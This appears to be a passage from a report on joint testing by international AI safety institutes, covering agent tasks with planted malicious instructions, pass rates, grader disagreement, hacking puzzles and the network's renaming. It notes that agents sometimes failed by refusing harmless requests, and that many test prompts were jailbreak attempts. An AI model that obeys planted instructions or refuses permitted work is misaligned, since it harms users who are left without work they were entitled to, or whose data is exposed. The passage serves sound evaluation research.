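Agents are harder to grade because they can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking, and 156 tasks in each language. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction planted in a file or two possible recipients with the same name. To pass these, the agent had to avoid the harm without simply refusing the task.

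The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger agent.

These pass rates are lower than the 85.1% and 73.7% in the multilingual exercise, and Seah and colleagues think they may point to greater safety problems with agents. But a failed task did not always mean harm. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. Tasks that nobody could grade also stayed in the total. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and a government that wants to know how often agents cause harm needs a separate figure for each.

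Two automated graders disagreed with people more often than the grader in the multilingual exercise had. One disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. If a grader's strictness changes with the language, differences in automated scores between languages partly reflect differences in grading.

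People also disagreed about the tasks. They could not agree on whether an agent that sends personal data to a doctor should first remove the patient's identity. One country's privacy law might require this, but doctors in another country would find the anonymized data useless.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia also tested two other models on hacking puzzles, where judging success depends much less on opinion. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied, including the instructions and the tools. On the easier set, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 puzzles, solving each in some attempts but not in others, so two institutes that each ran the test once could have reported different results for the same model.

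They could also differ over how to count. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle each time, it scores 30% when testers average its attempts. If they count the puzzle as solved after one success in ten attempts, the expected score is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The 97% is more relevant to a criminal who can keep trying, and the 30% to a company that needs reliable help.

### From safety to measurement

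The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised in their *Mission statement* (2024) to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to "minimize harm". In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

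The network still has the same ten members. Kenya is the only African member, and China, India and every country in Latin America remain outside. The United States did not take part in the two larger exercises, although it hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute's participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims would make it difficult to invite China, whose companies build some of the models that a joint assessment would need to cover.

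The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not appear to have published a fourth exercise in 2026. Its members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide applies some of the lessons of the exercises. For example, it tells testers to check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push testers towards whatever is easy to score automatically. The guide deals mainly with what models can do. It does not cover how to interpret results, or tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave, and of how much more they help a user than an ordinary internet search would.

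UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this work as a basis for trusting and adopting AI, and reports that members will next focus particularly on agents. The narrower purpose may have helped keep the group together. The United States did not endorse the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but it has stayed in a network that compares measurement methods. The narrower purpose also makes the joint risk assessments foreseen in 2024 look further away.

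### What a shared score can settle

To run the tests together, the institutes had to agree on how to define a refusal and which parts of a tool's code to translate. They also had to add a category for answers that fitted neither label. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English agent tasks. Officials who helped choose the prompts and grade the answers cannot easily dismiss the results as another country's propaganda. But the exercises did not measure whether the participants' views of AI risk became more similar, so the claim that joint tests bring governments closer to agreement remains mostly untested.

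Two governments can also accept the same test score and still disagree about the risk. Suppose both agree that a model gives harmful help in response to 15% of requests from fraudsters. If one expects 2,000 such requests a year and the other expects 40,000, they will expect 300 and 6,000 harmful answers. They may also disagree about how many of those answers lead to a theft that would not have happened anyway. Even if they agreed on the losses, they might disagree about whether a useful product justifies them.

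The exercises did not produce any of these later figures. Their prompts came from collections designed to provoke failures, and more than a third of those in the multilingual exercise were jailbreaking attempts, so even the 15% would be a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use. Estimating expected harm from a test score requires a risk model like the one SaferAI built for cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that, as of February 2026, the members had not agreed whether tests should use such models.

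Even with this limit, common tests are worth running. If the two governments had each used their own test, they would also be arguing about the 15%. Because they agree on that figure, they can compare police records to see whose estimate of the number of fraudsters is better. They would still differ over tolerance, but they could make that difference visible. France's institute advises testers with limited resources to work out beforehand which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. If, before a joint test, each government named the score at which it would restrict a model, everyone could see how far apart they were before anyone knew which company's model would fail.
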